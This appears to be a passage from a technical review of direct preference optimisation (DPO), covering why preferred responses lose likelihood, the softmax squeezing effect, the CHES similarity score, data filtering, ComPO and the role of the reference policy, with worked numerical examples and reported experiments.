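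The weights explain why some variants of DPO behave differently from it. IPO's ratio is also 1. SimPO, which averages log-probabilities over tokens and uses no reference policy, divides each weight by the length of its response. If the dispreferred response has 150 tokens and the preferred one 100, SimPO's ratio is 1.5, which lies inside the band in the example, but with the lengths swapped it is 0.67. Adding an SFT term increases $d_w$ without changing $d_l$, which can easily push the ratio above the band. CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) adds such a term to a DPO-like loss that has no reference policy. If $\beta=0.1$ and the SFT term has weight 1, then $d_l$ is at most 0.1 and the ratio is at least 11, far above 1.8. When Chen and colleagues measured CPO's ratio during training, it was often at or above the upper edge of the band, and both responses became more likely.

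The width of the band depends on how closely the two gradients align. If $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between them, the upper edge is $1/\rho^2$ times the lower one. In the example, $\rho$ is 0.83 and the upper edge is 1.44 times the lower. At $\rho=0.95$ it would be 1.11 times the lower, and if the gradients pointed in the same direction, the band would shrink to a single value. If $\rho$ is zero or negative, any positive weights work. Responses that the model represents alike tend to have closely aligned gradients, which makes the band narrow and a fixed ratio more likely to fall outside it.

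The band applies to one pair at one moment, and its edges move as the gradients change. A fixed ratio that falls inside the band for one pair early in training can therefore fall outside it later, or for another pair. In Chen and colleagues' runs with models from 410 million to 7 billion parameters, losses that kept the ratio inside the band usually lowered the dispreferred response without lowering the preferred one, and rescaling the weights during training to keep the ratio near the middle of the band made this more common. The derivation is again first-order, so it has the weakness that the GPT-2 test exposed.

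### Softmax and the squeezing effect

The dot products describe how the two responses in a pair affect each other, but not which other responses gain the lost probability. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) traced much of this shift in probability to the softmax.

Suppose a model has four possible outputs, with probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and training only pushes the last one down. The gradient of the last output's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 minus its probability. With respect to each other logit, the gradient is minus the probability of that logit's output. A step of size 2 against this gradient lowers the last logit by $2\times0.95=1.9$ and raises each other logit by twice its output's probability, so the most likely output's logit rises the most (by 1.2, compared with 0.5 for the second output and 0.2 for the third).

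| Output | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | +1.2 | 0.786 |
| Second | 0.25 | +0.5 | 0.163 |
| Third | 0.10 | +0.2 | 0.048 |
| Fourth (pushed down) | 0.05 | −1.9 | 0.003 |

The fourth output's probability falls by 0.047, but the first output's rises by 0.186. About three quarters of that gain comes from the second and third outputs, which training never targeted. Their logits rise, but by less than the first output's, and softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They proved that, for a simple classifier with fixed features, pushing an output down always lowers its probability and always raises that of the most likely of the other outputs. The effect on the remaining outputs depends on the starting distribution.

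For a small step, the same gradient implies that an output other than the target gains probability only if its own probability exceeds the sum of all the squared probabilities minus the target's probability. In the example, this threshold is $0.435-0.05=0.385$, and only the first output is above it. The threshold is higher when a few outputs hold most of the probability, because the sum of squares is larger, and when the target is unlikely, because less is subtracted. If training pushes down the first output instead, the threshold is negative, so all the others gain. With the same step size, the probabilities become 0.314, 0.480, 0.142 and 0.064. In a uniform distribution, the lost probability spreads evenly over the other outputs.

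### Why a single token should be safe

DPO never pushes one response down in isolation, because it pushes another up at the same time. With one-token responses, both pushes act on the same distribution. Raising the preferred token with step size $s$ changes the logits by $s(e_w-p)$, where $p$ is the vector of current probabilities and $e_w$ is 1 for the preferred token and 0 elsewhere. Lowering the dispreferred token changes them by $-s(e_l-p)$. Added together, the two give

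$$s(e_w-p)-s(e_l-p)=s(e_w-e_l)$$

In the DPO gradient, the two normalisation terms containing $p$, which cause the squeezing, cancel. If each token has its own independent logit, a step raises the preferred token's logit by $s$, lowers the dispreferred token's by $s$, and leaves the others unchanged, so the preferred token must gain probability. If the third output in the example is preferred and the fourth dispreferred, a DPO step of size 2 raises the third's probability from 0.10 to 0.463 and lowers the first's from 0.60 to 0.376.

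The result is the same if training changes only the model's last layer and leaves the internal representation of the prompt (its hidden state) fixed. Yuan and colleagues proved a version of the result in this setting. But Razin and colleagues saw preferred tokens become less likely in their one-token experiment, where training could change the whole model. The drop must therefore come from shared features. When training changes the hidden state, it changes all the tokens' logits together, and some can rise by more than the preferred token's.

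In longer responses, the cancellation also fails after the two responses diverge. Before the first token where they differ, the upward and downward pushes are equal and opposite, so they have no net effect. At that token, they act on the same distribution, as in the one-token case. After it, the model predicts each response's next token from different preceding text. The downward push on the dispreferred response's later tokens then has no upward push in the same context to cancel its normalisation term, so squeezing can occur there. Ren and Sutherland accept that the pushes cancel when the contexts are identical, but argue that squeezing dominates when the contexts are dissimilar.

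Squeezing could not lower the probability of the preferred response if the logits in each context were independent, because training would only raise the probabilities of that response's tokens or leave them unchanged. Squeezing explains where probability goes in contexts where training pushes tokens down, and shared parameters spread the effect to other contexts, including those of the preferred response.

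This can happen through words that both responses share after the point where they differ. Suppose the model gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.8 after "Negative". DPO pushes the word's logit up in proportion to $1-0.9=0.1$ for the preferred response and down in proportion to $1-0.8=0.2$ for the dispreferred one. If the model uses nearly the same features in both contexts, the larger downward push makes "sentiment" less likely in both. Yuan and colleagues proved a general version of this, assuming the model is at least as confident of the shared words after the preferred word as after the dispreferred one. Each further shared word then lowers the preferred response's probability a little more, which fits their finding that the longer ending caused the larger fall.

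### Squeezing in language models

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in real models by training Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset or from UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked responses that were not in the training pairs: ChatGPT's rephrasings of the paired responses, answers to other questions, and random strings of words. Nearly all of these became less likely during DPO. The likelihood of rephrasings of the preferred response fell more slowly than that of rephrasings of the dispreferred one, as expected if each push spreads to similar text.

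Since probabilities sum to one, other tokens must have gained probability. Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred responses. The sum of these rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, faster than the preferred response's log-probability had risen during SFT (from −130 to −90). This shows that the distributions became more peaked, with more probability on the most likely token at each position, as the squeezing effect predicts. It doesn't identify a particular response that gained the probability, because the most likely tokens don't necessarily form a sensible text and can change during training. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the more peaked distributions could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

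### Why off-policy pairs are worse

The squeezing effect is strongest when the response being pushed down is already unlikely. In the four-output example, pushing down the fourth output raises only the first, while pushing down the first raises all the rest. Off-policy responses are often more susceptible to the effect because the model in training tends to give them a lower probability than its own on-policy responses.

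DPO's gradient includes a factor that shrinks as the margin grows, but it offers limited protection. The factor depends on how far the probabilities have moved since the start of training, not on how low they are, so a response that was extremely unlikely at the start gets the same initial push as a likely one. The factor also shrinks slowly when $\beta$ is small. If $\beta=0.1$, the preferred response's probability hasn't changed, and the dispreferred one's log-probability has fallen by 20, making it 485 million times less likely, the margin is still only 2. The factor $\sigma(-2)$ is then 0.12, about a quarter of its starting value of 0.5. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes squeezing in models that process both images and text to the same weakness. In these models, squeezing comes from "easy negatives", dispreferred responses that the model already separates well from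 the preferred ones but that still produce large, noisy gradients.

Ren and Sutherland tested the explanation by making the dispreferred responses more likely before DPO. They ran SFT on both responses in each pair instead of only the preferred one, then ran DPO as usual. Other responses lost probability more slowly, and the model's confidence in its first choices grew less. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one with normal SFT, winning 47% of comparisons with ChatGPT as judge. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude. Training a model on bad answers first seems unlikely to help otherwise, so the improvement is fairly good evidence that the low starting probability was part of the problem. In a separate comparison, more epochs of ordinary SFT before DPO made all the tracked responses fall faster, which also fits the explanation because SFT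 makes the distributions more peaked.

On-policy data does not always prevent likelihood displacement, though. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the preferred responses also became less likely, even though the pairs were on-policy. Most of those pairs consisted of two refusals, so pushing down the likelihood of one could lower the other's through shared parameters, even though neither response was unusual for the model.

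### The curvature account

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, describe squeezing in terms of curvature, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes in a given direction. They use the same simple classifier as Ren and Sutherland and follow the residual, the difference between the model's probabilities and a target that is 1 for the labelled output and 0 for the rest. With a small step size $s$ on the logits, ordinary training multiplies the residual's component along a direction of curvature $\lambda$ by about $1-s\lambda$, so the component shrinks. A downward push multiplies it by about $1+s\lambda$, so it grows, and does so fastest where the curvature is highest.

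In the four-output example, the curvatures are about 0.370, 0.135 and 0.060. The direction with the largest curvature raises the first output's logit and lowers the other three, with the second falling the most. This nearly matches the squeezing pattern, so the account explains why pushing a response down tends so strongly to make the most likely output even more likely.

It also suggests sharpness-aware minimisation as a remedy. This training method takes the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher and applies it at the current point. It was designed to find solutions where the loss stays low throughout the neighbourhood. For a downward push, Luo and colleagues show that a shift of size $r$ with the right sign changes the growth factor to about $1+s(\lambda-r\lambda^2)$. The correction depends on the square of the curvature $\lambda$, so it acts mainly on the steep directions.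 With $r=1$ in the example, growth slows by 37% in the steepest direction and 6% in the flattest.

Full sharpness-aware training nearly doubles the computation needed for training. Luo and colleagues shift only the output layer, which adds 2–3% to the training time. When they trained Pythia-2.8B on the Reddit summaries, sharpness-aware training raised the log-probability of the preferred summaries, slowed the fall of the dispreferred ones and stopped the model's most confident responses from gaining probability. GPT-5-mini judged the model's responses against the dataset's preferred ones. With the output-layer version, the model's win rate rose from 34.8% to 36.6% for summaries and from 56.4% to 60.5% for dialogue. A shift ten times larger cut the summary win rate to 29.9%, below plain DPO.

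Luo and colleagues also repeated the refusal experiment on Gemma-2B-IT:

| Training | Refusal rate, training prompts | Refusal rate, test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| DPO with sharpness-aware training | 81.4% | 75.4% |

The method had much less harm to prevent here than in Razin and colleagues' run, where DPO cut the same model's refusal rate on the training prompts to 54.8%. The test percentages match a set of 65 prompts, so the two kinds of DPO differ by three prompts. Sharpness-aware training also improves ordinary supervised learning, which has no downward push, so better win rates alone don't show that the method worked by reducing squeezing. The log-probability curves are more direct evidence. The theory covers only one push at a time with fixed features, and leaves out the influence between contexts that displacement requires.

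### What the downward push contributes

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, found reasons to be cautious about weakening or removing the downward push, despite the trouble it causes. They trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B with DPO on UltraFeedback and collected each finished model's answers to prompts it had not trained on. They then went back to earlier checkpoints and calculated whether the upward and downward halves of the DPO gradient would each have made those answers more likely. Because the gradient is the sum of the two halves, they could measure each half separately at the same point in training, which log-probability curves don't allow.

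For new prompts from UltraFeedback, the upward half accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final answers. For prompts from a different dataset, HH-RLHF, the upward half moved the model towards its final answers early in training while the downward half moved it away, and later the two swapped roles. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar switch on the HH-RLHF prompts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the downward push may help DPO generalise to prompts unlike those in the training data.

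A model's final answers may not be good, so moving towards them does not prove that the model is improving. Wang and colleagues therefore also removed the upward and downward pushes in turn, each during the phase when it moved the model away from its final answers. Win rates fell in both cases. Early in training, the downward push seems useful because it restrains the upward one, even while it moves the model away from its final answers. Wang and colleagues also warn against assuming that the squeezing effect, which Ren and Sutherland proved for a single update, describes whole training runs, since the upward push and the model's changing state can alter the result.

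*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that downward pushes also occur in machine unlearning, which trains a model to forget particular content, and in reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO. GRPO samples a group of answers to a prompt, then raises the likelihood of those that score above the group's average and lowers the likelihood of the rest. A wrong answer may share many steps with a correct one, so lowering its likelihood can also hold back the correct answer's likelihood, an effect called "lazy likelihood displacement". But GRPO keeps sampling new answers from the current model, so the answers it trains on are seldom as unlikely as off-policy ones. When Wang and colleagues trained Gemma4-E4B with GRPO to call software functions, the downward pushes mostly offset the movement towards the final answers that the upward pushes produced, with no later switch like the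 one in DPO. They interpret this as a sign that the downward pushes keep the model exploring other answers, though they did not test whether those answers were better.

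## Why similar response pairs cause the largest drops

DPO lowers the probability of the preferred response when that response's gradient overlaps too strongly with the dispreferred response's gradient. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) computed the dot product of the two gradients for test pairs from UltraFeedback, using a Llama-3-8B model after SFT. It was positive in 71.4% of pairs, which means the gradients overlapped at least somewhat. They attribute this to the way the dataset was built, in which different models answered each prompt and GPT-4 picked a preferred and a dispreferred answer, so the two often have similar meanings. In one pair, both answers say that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and the preferred one adds only that he is the protagonist.

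Two responses can be similar in their words, in their meaning, or only in some feature of the model's internal state. Razin and colleagues worked out which kind of similarity should matter, used the result to define a score that can be computed for a pair before training, and removed the pairs with the worst scores.

### Embeddings and unembeddings

To predict each token, a language model first uses a neural network to turn the prompt and the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding $h$ (also called the hidden state). It then computes a logit for each token $z$ in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of $h$ with a stored vector for that token, its unembedding $W_z$. Tokens whose unembeddings point in the same direction as $h$ therefore tend to be likely.

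Razin and colleagues simplify the mathematics by assuming that training can move each hidden embedding freely, as if it were a parameter. In a real network, shared layers produce the hidden embeddings, so moving one usually moves others. They also assume infinitely small training steps, so that the loss never rises and any fall in the preferred response's probability counts as displacement.

Take one pair of one-token responses. Let $p_w$ and $p_l$ be the probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred tokens, $W_w$ and $W_l$ their unembeddings, and $\bar W$ the average of all unembeddings, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. Up to a positive factor, the preferred token's log-probability changes at the rate

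$$(W_w-\bar W)\cdot(W_w-W_l)\;+\;(1-p_w+p_l)\,\|h\|^2$$

The first term is the effect of moving the hidden embedding, which DPO pushes in the direction $W_w-W_l$. The second is the effect of moving the unembeddings, and it is never negative. Any fall in the preferred token's log-probability must therefore come from the first term, which expands to include two parts that can lower it. One grows with $W_w\cdot W_l$, the similarity of the two tokens' unembeddings. The other grows when tokens outside the pair, especially likely ones, have unembeddings that point in the direction $W_w-W_l$. A second theorem shows which outside tokens gain probability. Apart from an amount that is the same for all of them, each one's log-probability rises in proportion to $W_z\cdot(W_w-W_l)$.

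### No, Never and Yes in one dimension

A vocabulary of three tokens with one-number vectors is enough to show how this can favour an opposite. Let the unembeddings be 1 for No, 1.5 for Never and −1 for Yes, and let the hidden embedding start at 1. Train the model to prefer No over Never with $\beta=1$, moving only the hidden embedding:

| Hidden embedding | No | Never | Yes | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
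| 1 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.576 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.474 |
| −1 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.313 |

The unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never" is −0.5, so every training step lowers the hidden embedding. The probability of "No" rises slightly at first, then drops below its starting value once the hidden embedding is under about 0.2. By the time the embedding reaches −1, "No" has lost more than two thirds of its probability, and the model answers "Yes" 82% of the time. The DPO loss falls throughout because "Never" loses probability even faster than "No".

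The drop depends on which response raters prefer as well as on how similar the two responses are. Never lies in the same direction as No but further out, so moving away from Never also means moving away from No. If raters had preferred Never over No, the hidden embedding would have moved up instead, and Never would have a probability of 0.73 when the embedding reached 2.

The example also freezes the unembeddings. If they trained at the same rate as the hidden embedding, the second term of the formula would start at 1.23 and the first at only 0.10 in magnitude, so No would become more likely. In a real model, displacement occurs only if the first term is negative enough to outweigh the second, as it evidently was in the one-prompt experiment.

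Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, so the direction $W_w-W_l$ can have both a part along the preferred token's unembedding and a part orthogonal to it. The orthogonal part comes entirely from the dispreferred token. Directions in this space often correspond to features of meaning, so a large orthogonal part could raise the probability of tokens unrelated to the preferred one. Razin and colleagues measured both parts for the six pairs in their one-prompt experiment, and the orthogonal part was larger every time. In Gemma-2B, with No preferred over Never, the orthogonal part was 3.14 and the other part was 0.16.

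This is weaker support than it looks, because when two unembeddings have the same length, the part at right angles is larger than the parallel part whenever they point even slightly the same way, and many harmless pairs do. In Llama-3-8B, the ratio of the two parts was 1.45 for Yes over No, where the lost probability went to other spellings of yes. It was only 1.06 for Sure over Yes, where Maybe, No and Never were among the tokens that gained probability early. The geometry explains how probability can move to an opposite answer, but the size of the right-angle part does not predict when this will happen.

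### From tokens to the CHES score

For longer responses, the similarity between the hidden embeddings of different contexts also matters. Under the assumption that training can change each context's hidden embedding independently, contexts can affect one another only through their shared unembeddings. When training updates the unembeddings for one context, the logits in another context change in proportion to the dot product of the two contexts' hidden embeddings.

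Write $h^w_k$ for the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the preferred response, and $h^l_k$ for the same in the dispreferred one. Razin and colleagues proved that, besides the effect of the first differing tokens, the preferred response falls faster the larger this quantity is:

$$\sum_{k}\sum_{k'}\alpha^-_{k,k'}\;h^w_k\cdot h^l_{k'}\;-\;\sum_{k}\sum_{k'}\alpha^+_{k,k'}\;h^w_k\cdot h^w_{k'}$$

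The first sum compares the preferred response with the dispreferred one, and the second compares the preferred response with itself. Each coefficient $\alpha$ lies between −2 and 2 and is the dot product of the model's prediction errors at two positions. The error at a position is the one-hot vector for the next token in the response minus the model's predicted probabilities. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.8 and two others 0.1 each at both positions, and each response continues with a different one of the two less likely tokens, the coefficient is 0.46. If the model had instead given those two tokens 0.5 each at both positions, the coefficient would be −0.5.

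Computing all these coefficients would be laborious, so Razin and colleagues set every one of them to 1. Their justification is that the coefficients are mostly positive: on average, over 69% were, across three models and two datasets. With equal coefficients the double sums collapse into products of simple sums. If $H_w=\sum_k h^w_k$ and $H_l=\sum_k h^l_k$, what remains is the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

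$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w,y_l)=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

A higher score should mean a larger fall in the preferred response's likelihood. The formula has the same shape as the condition under which DPO lowers that likelihood, $g_w\cdot g_l>\|g_w\|^2$, with summed hidden embeddings in place of gradients. The score takes much less compute to evaluate, because it needs only a single forward pass over the data and no gradients. But it is a rough proxy, because nearly a third of the coefficients have the wrong sign and the free-embedding assumption leaves out every layer below the last. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether it works.

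### Does the score find the right pairs?

Razin and colleagues scored 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and took 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking: the lowest scores, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the highest scores. They trained a separate copy of the model on each subset for one epoch of DPO, repeated this for a total of three runs, and recorded the change in the average log-probability of that subset's preferred responses. They did the same with AlpacaFarm, a dataset of human judgements, and with IPO as the loss. They used OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B.

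As predicted, the likelihood of preferred responses fell more in subsets with higher CHES scores, and it rose in the subsets with the lowest scores. Ranking the pairs by the dot product of only the two final hidden embeddings did not predict the drops. The likelihood of preferred responses rose in almost every subset chosen that way, and the few drops were small.

Response length complicates the result because it also affects the score. The dispreferred response is often the longer one in high-scoring pairs and the shorter one in low-scoring pairs. One high-scoring pair has a preferred fishtail braid tutorial of 268 tokens and a dispreferred one of 564, while one low-scoring pair has a preferred crab bisque recipe of 508 tokens and a dispreferred non-answer of 16. Hidden embeddings in current models nearly always have a positive dot product (over 99% of the time for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback),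 so each extra token in the dispreferred response usually adds to the score.

Response length alone can change the score greatly. Suppose every hidden embedding has norm 1 and a dot product of 0.5 with every other. A 100-token preferred response and a 200-token dispreferred one then score about 4,950. With the lengths swapped, the score is about −10,100, even though the two pairs are equally similar.

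The test did not include a ranking by length alone, so we don't know how much of the score's success comes from length. Length could itself help cause the drops, however, because a response's gradient is a sum over its tokens. A longer dispreferred response therefore tends to have a larger gradient, which is one of the conditions for both responses to become less likely.

### Rival explanations

Pal and colleagues argued in 2024 that displacement arises from pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that few insertions, deletions and substitutions turn one response into the other. Razin and colleagues also ranked the UltraFeedback pairs by edit distance, adjusted for length, and it predicted displacement no better than the final hidden embeddings had. Edit distance in tokens also can't distinguish between pairs of different one-token responses, because each pair is one substitution apart,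 whether it is No and Never or No and Yes.

Pal and colleagues had, however, shown the effect in controlled settings with nearly identical responses, a result nobody disputes. Yuan and colleagues help explain why it doesn't carry over to ordinary data. In their GPT-2 sentiment test, they compared gradients word by word for pairs of the form "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement", with "negative" replacing "positive" in the dispreferred version. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, which is harmless. The gradients for the words shared by both responses were much more alike, and for some words almost the same.

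The position of an edit therefore matters as much as its size, because the shared tokens after it can lower the likelihood of the preferred response. A pair that differs only in its second token, followed by fifty shared tokens, has the same edit distance as a pair that differs only in its last token, but the likelihood of its preferred response can fall much further. Pairs made by minimal revision can still train models well, as described later in a comparison of four datasets.

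Tajwar and colleagues, also in 2024, pointed to limited model capacity and the number of training examples as causes. The one-prompt experiment showed that neither is necessary for the drops, though either could still make them larger. The experiment did not systematically compare model sizes, so it leaves the effect of capacity open. Razin and colleagues proved that training on multiple examples can make the drops larger.

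Their theorem covers one-token responses. Another pair in the dataset, with its own prompt, changes the log-probability of the preferred token $y_w$ on prompt $x$ in proportion to the dot product of the two prompts' hidden embeddings times a coefficient. The coefficient is made up as follows:

- plus 1 if the other pair also prefers $y_w$;
- minus 1 if the other pair disprefers $y_w$;
- plus the probability that the model, on prompt $x$, gives to the other pair's dispreferred token, minus the probability it gives to the other pair's preferred token.

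For the prompts in the one-prompt experiment, all the dot products were positive, so the sign of the coefficient determines whether training on another pair raises or lowers the probability of the preferred response. Suppose raters want No on this prompt, and the model gives No 0.36, Yes 0.05 and Maybe 0.01. Another pair that prefers Yes over No has a coefficient of $-1+0.36-0.05=-0.69$ and lowers the probability of No, as expected, because it contradicts the raters' preference here. A pair that prefers Yes over Maybe doesn't contradict that preference, but its coefficient is $0.01-0.05=-0.04$, so it also lowers the probability of No slightly. One such pair has little effect, but a dataset may contain thousands. This fits the finding of Kim and colleagues that a step on a whole dataset lowered the probability of many preferred responses.

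Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues had suspected that the SFT phase that usually precedes DPO caused the drop. The probability of preferred tokens also fell in models that had skipped SFT, so SFT isn't required either, although it may affect where the probability goes. Of the candidate predictors, similarity in the model's own hidden embeddings has the best support, though the reservation about length still applies.

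### Filtering out the similar pairs

If similar pairs do the damage, removing them should prevent it. Razin and colleagues tried this in their refusal experiment, where DPO had cut refusals sharply in two models that it was supposed to make more cautious. They ranked the training pairs by a version of the score that corrects for length:

$$\frac{H_w\cdot H_l}{|y_w|\,|y_l|}-\frac{\|H_w\|^2}{|y_w|^2}$$

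With the correction, both orderings in the calculation with 100 and 200 tokens score within 0.01 of zero. This matters for refusals, which are usually shorter than compliant answers. Training is meant to teach the model to prefer a refusal to a compliant answer in such pairs, but the original score would tend to flag them as likely to cause displacement because the dispreferred response is longer. The corrected score ranked these mixed pairs as less similar than pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers.

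DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest corrected scores raised the refusal rates of both Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The main alternative to this filtering was DPO on all the pairs with an added SFT term. Razin and colleagues tried three weights for that term and kept the one that gave the highest refusal rate on the training prompts. The SFT term also prevented the drop in refusal rates, but it raised them less than filtering did.

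With the SFT term, the preferred responses' log-probability rose by an average of 20.2 in Gemma and 28.6 in Llama. With filtering it fell, yet filtering was more effective at teaching refusal. A plausible reason is that the SFT term counteracts the fall in likelihood without changing the data, so most of the pairs still compared one refusal with another.

The filtering result calls for caution because less training also does less damage, and Razin and colleagues report no run on a random 5% of the pairs to rule out this explanation. The training set had about 370 pairs, so 5% is 18 or 19, which fit into a single batch of 32. One epoch on them would be one update of the model, against about twelve for the full set. Results were similar when they kept up to 15%, or about 55 pairs, but refusal rates fell again beyond that. The mixed pairs may have run out at that point and similar ones entered,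 but keeping more pairs also means more updates.

Two other experiments support similarity as the explanation. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two compliant answers, refusal rates dropped as they had with the full set. Over 70% of the prompts had yielded two refusals, so the second group held at most about 110 pairs, and even this smaller dataset did not prevent the drop. They also built a full-sized dataset in which every pair contained a refusal and a compliant answer, both taken from other models and labelled by people. With this dataset, refusal rates did not drop, and the preferred responses' log-probability rose by 54.6 in Gemma and 24.9 in Llama. That run is not a perfect control because it used a learning rate five times lower, the highest at which training was stable.

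Filtering removed 95% of the data. This may be a small loss for refusals, since a model learns little about when to refuse from a ranking of two refusals. The loss could be larger in a general dataset, where two similar answers may differ in exactly the detail that raters cared about, such as one wrong step in a calculation. Razin and colleagues did not test whether filtering helps with general instruction following.

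### Keeping the similar pairs but using them differently

One alternative is to keep such pairs in the loss but penalise the dispreferred response less. Yang and colleagues multiply that response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ slightly below 1, which raises the ratio of the incentive weights from 1 to $1/f$. They show that, after one step, the preferred response's log-probability is higher than under DPO by an amount proportional to $1-f$ and to the dot product of the two gradients. The change therefore helps most where the gradients overlap most, but it makes the preferred response less likely than under DPO in the minority of pairs where the dot product is negative. It usually also reduces the separation between the two responses.

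ComPO (comparison-based preference optimisation), first presented in 2025, takes such pairs out of the DPO loss and learns from them by trial and error. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, its 2026 extension, describes the procedure. It first sets aside the pairs whose two log-probabilities under the reference policy differ by at most 3, and trains on the rest with DPO. Then, for each batch of near-tied pairs, it does the following:

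1. It makes many small random changes to the model's output layer, 1,600 for Mistral-7B and 1,800 for Llama-3-8B.
2. It checks whether each change makes the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely. A change must do both to count as a success.
3. It moves the weights towards the successful changes and away from the others, adjusting only the entries with the clearest signal, and skips the update if too few changes succeeded.

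Here, a wider margin between two likelihoods never counts as a success if both fall. Only the output layer changes, so the hidden embeddings stay fixed, which rules out the kind of drift that turned "No" into "Yes" in the one-dimensional example.

The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with a fixed set of baseline answers. The win rates are adjusted for answer length.

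| Model | DPO on all pairs | DPO without near-tied pairs | The same, then ComPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Base | 9.7% | 9.4% | 11.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 24.1% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 4.1% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32.6% | 32.9% | 35.8% |

Discarding the near-tied pairs made almost no difference by itself. This is consistent with the filtering result for refusals, because a near tie in likelihood is different from a high CHES score. Two unrelated answers can be equally likely, and two near-copies can differ widely in likelihood if their lengths differ. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* itself suggests that CHES might sort the pairs better.

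ComPO then added one to three points using only 100 near-tied pairs. The gain for Mistral-7B-Instruct is probably overstated, because its 26.2% matches the best of five runs in a separate test with the same number of random changes. Those runs averaged 25.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.9. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark with an AI judge but no correction for length, the same model scored 14.4% with DPO and 10.5% after ComPO. The other three models' scores were level with their DPO scores or slightly higher.

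Direct evidence about displacement is limited. In one run on a single pair with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ComPO raised the preferred response's log-probability by 0.033 and lowered the dispreferred one's by 0.110. Both changes were in the intended direction, but the procedure selects for that, and they are tiny compared with the falls of 48 and 59 in the refusal experiment. The method is also slow. At the reported speed, running 1,600 trials for each of 100 pairs would take nearly four hours on 30 graphics processors.

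The 2026 extension of ComPO has the model generate answers to unlabelled prompts, then makes the next update smaller the further the likelihood of those answers has drifted above their likelihood under the reference policy. It also returns to batches that earlier produced a usable update. On Qwen3-4B-Base, with GPT-4.1 as judge, the length-corrected win rate was 15.3% after DPO, 16.2% with the original ComPO and 18.6% with both additions. Two other small models improved in the same order. All these benchmarks measure general helpfulness. Nobody has yet reported running ComPO on the refusal pairs, where discarding the similar ones made the clearest difference.

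## What the reference policy in the standard loss fails to hold in place

The frozen reference policy in DPO's loss does not ensure that the preferred response stays near its original likelihood. The RLHF objective from which DPO is derived penalises any departure from the reference, across every response the model might write. But for each preference pair, the DPO loss contains only the reference probabilities of the two responses, which combine into a single constant, the reference's log-ratio between them.

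*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* proves that DPO matches RLHF only if the RLHF solution favours the responses people prefer. If the reference favours the dispreferred response ten to one and β = 1, the preferred response's reward must be more than 2.3 higher to meet this condition. With a smaller difference, the RLHF solution still favours the dispreferred response. So the reference influences the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, sometimes too much, but does not constrain the probability of either one.

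### The argument that a decline is to be expected

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues argued that falling likelihoods follow from simple algebra. Draw responses from the reference policy and average their implicit rewards under the trained policy $\pi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\big)$$

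A KL divergence is never negative, so this average starts at zero and drops below it as soon as the two policies differ. Suppose the reference gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each, training changes them to 0.8 and 0.2, and β = 1. The implicit rewards are log 1.6 = 0.470 and log 0.4 = −0.916. Their average is −0.223, because losing 0.3 of probability lowers one reward by more than gaining 0.3 raises the other.

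Developers often make the reference policy by running SFT on the preferred responses alone. Samples from the reference should then resemble the preferred responses, so the preferred responses' average implicit reward should fall too.

The identity is exact, but it doesn't determine how the preferred response's probability changes. In the example, if the preferred response is the one that rose to 0.8, its implicit reward is positive. The conclusion holds only if the preferred responses are a random sample from the reference policy, which is doubtful for two reasons.

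One is that raters select them. Suppose developers draw both responses in each pair from the reference. All the responses pooled together are then a random sample, but the winners are not. If the average margin is $M$, the identity implies that on fresh pairs the preferred responses' average implicit reward is

$$\frac{M}{2}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\big)$$

In the example, this is 0.693 − 0.223 = 0.470. The log-probability of preferred responses falls on average only if the policy moves far enough for the KL term to exceed half the margin, and the identity does not imply that it will.

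The other is that the identity averages over everything the reference could write, whereas developers usually track the responses in the training set. For example, continuing SFT on the same preferred responses changes the policy, so fresh samples from the reference become less likely on average, but the training responses become more likely.

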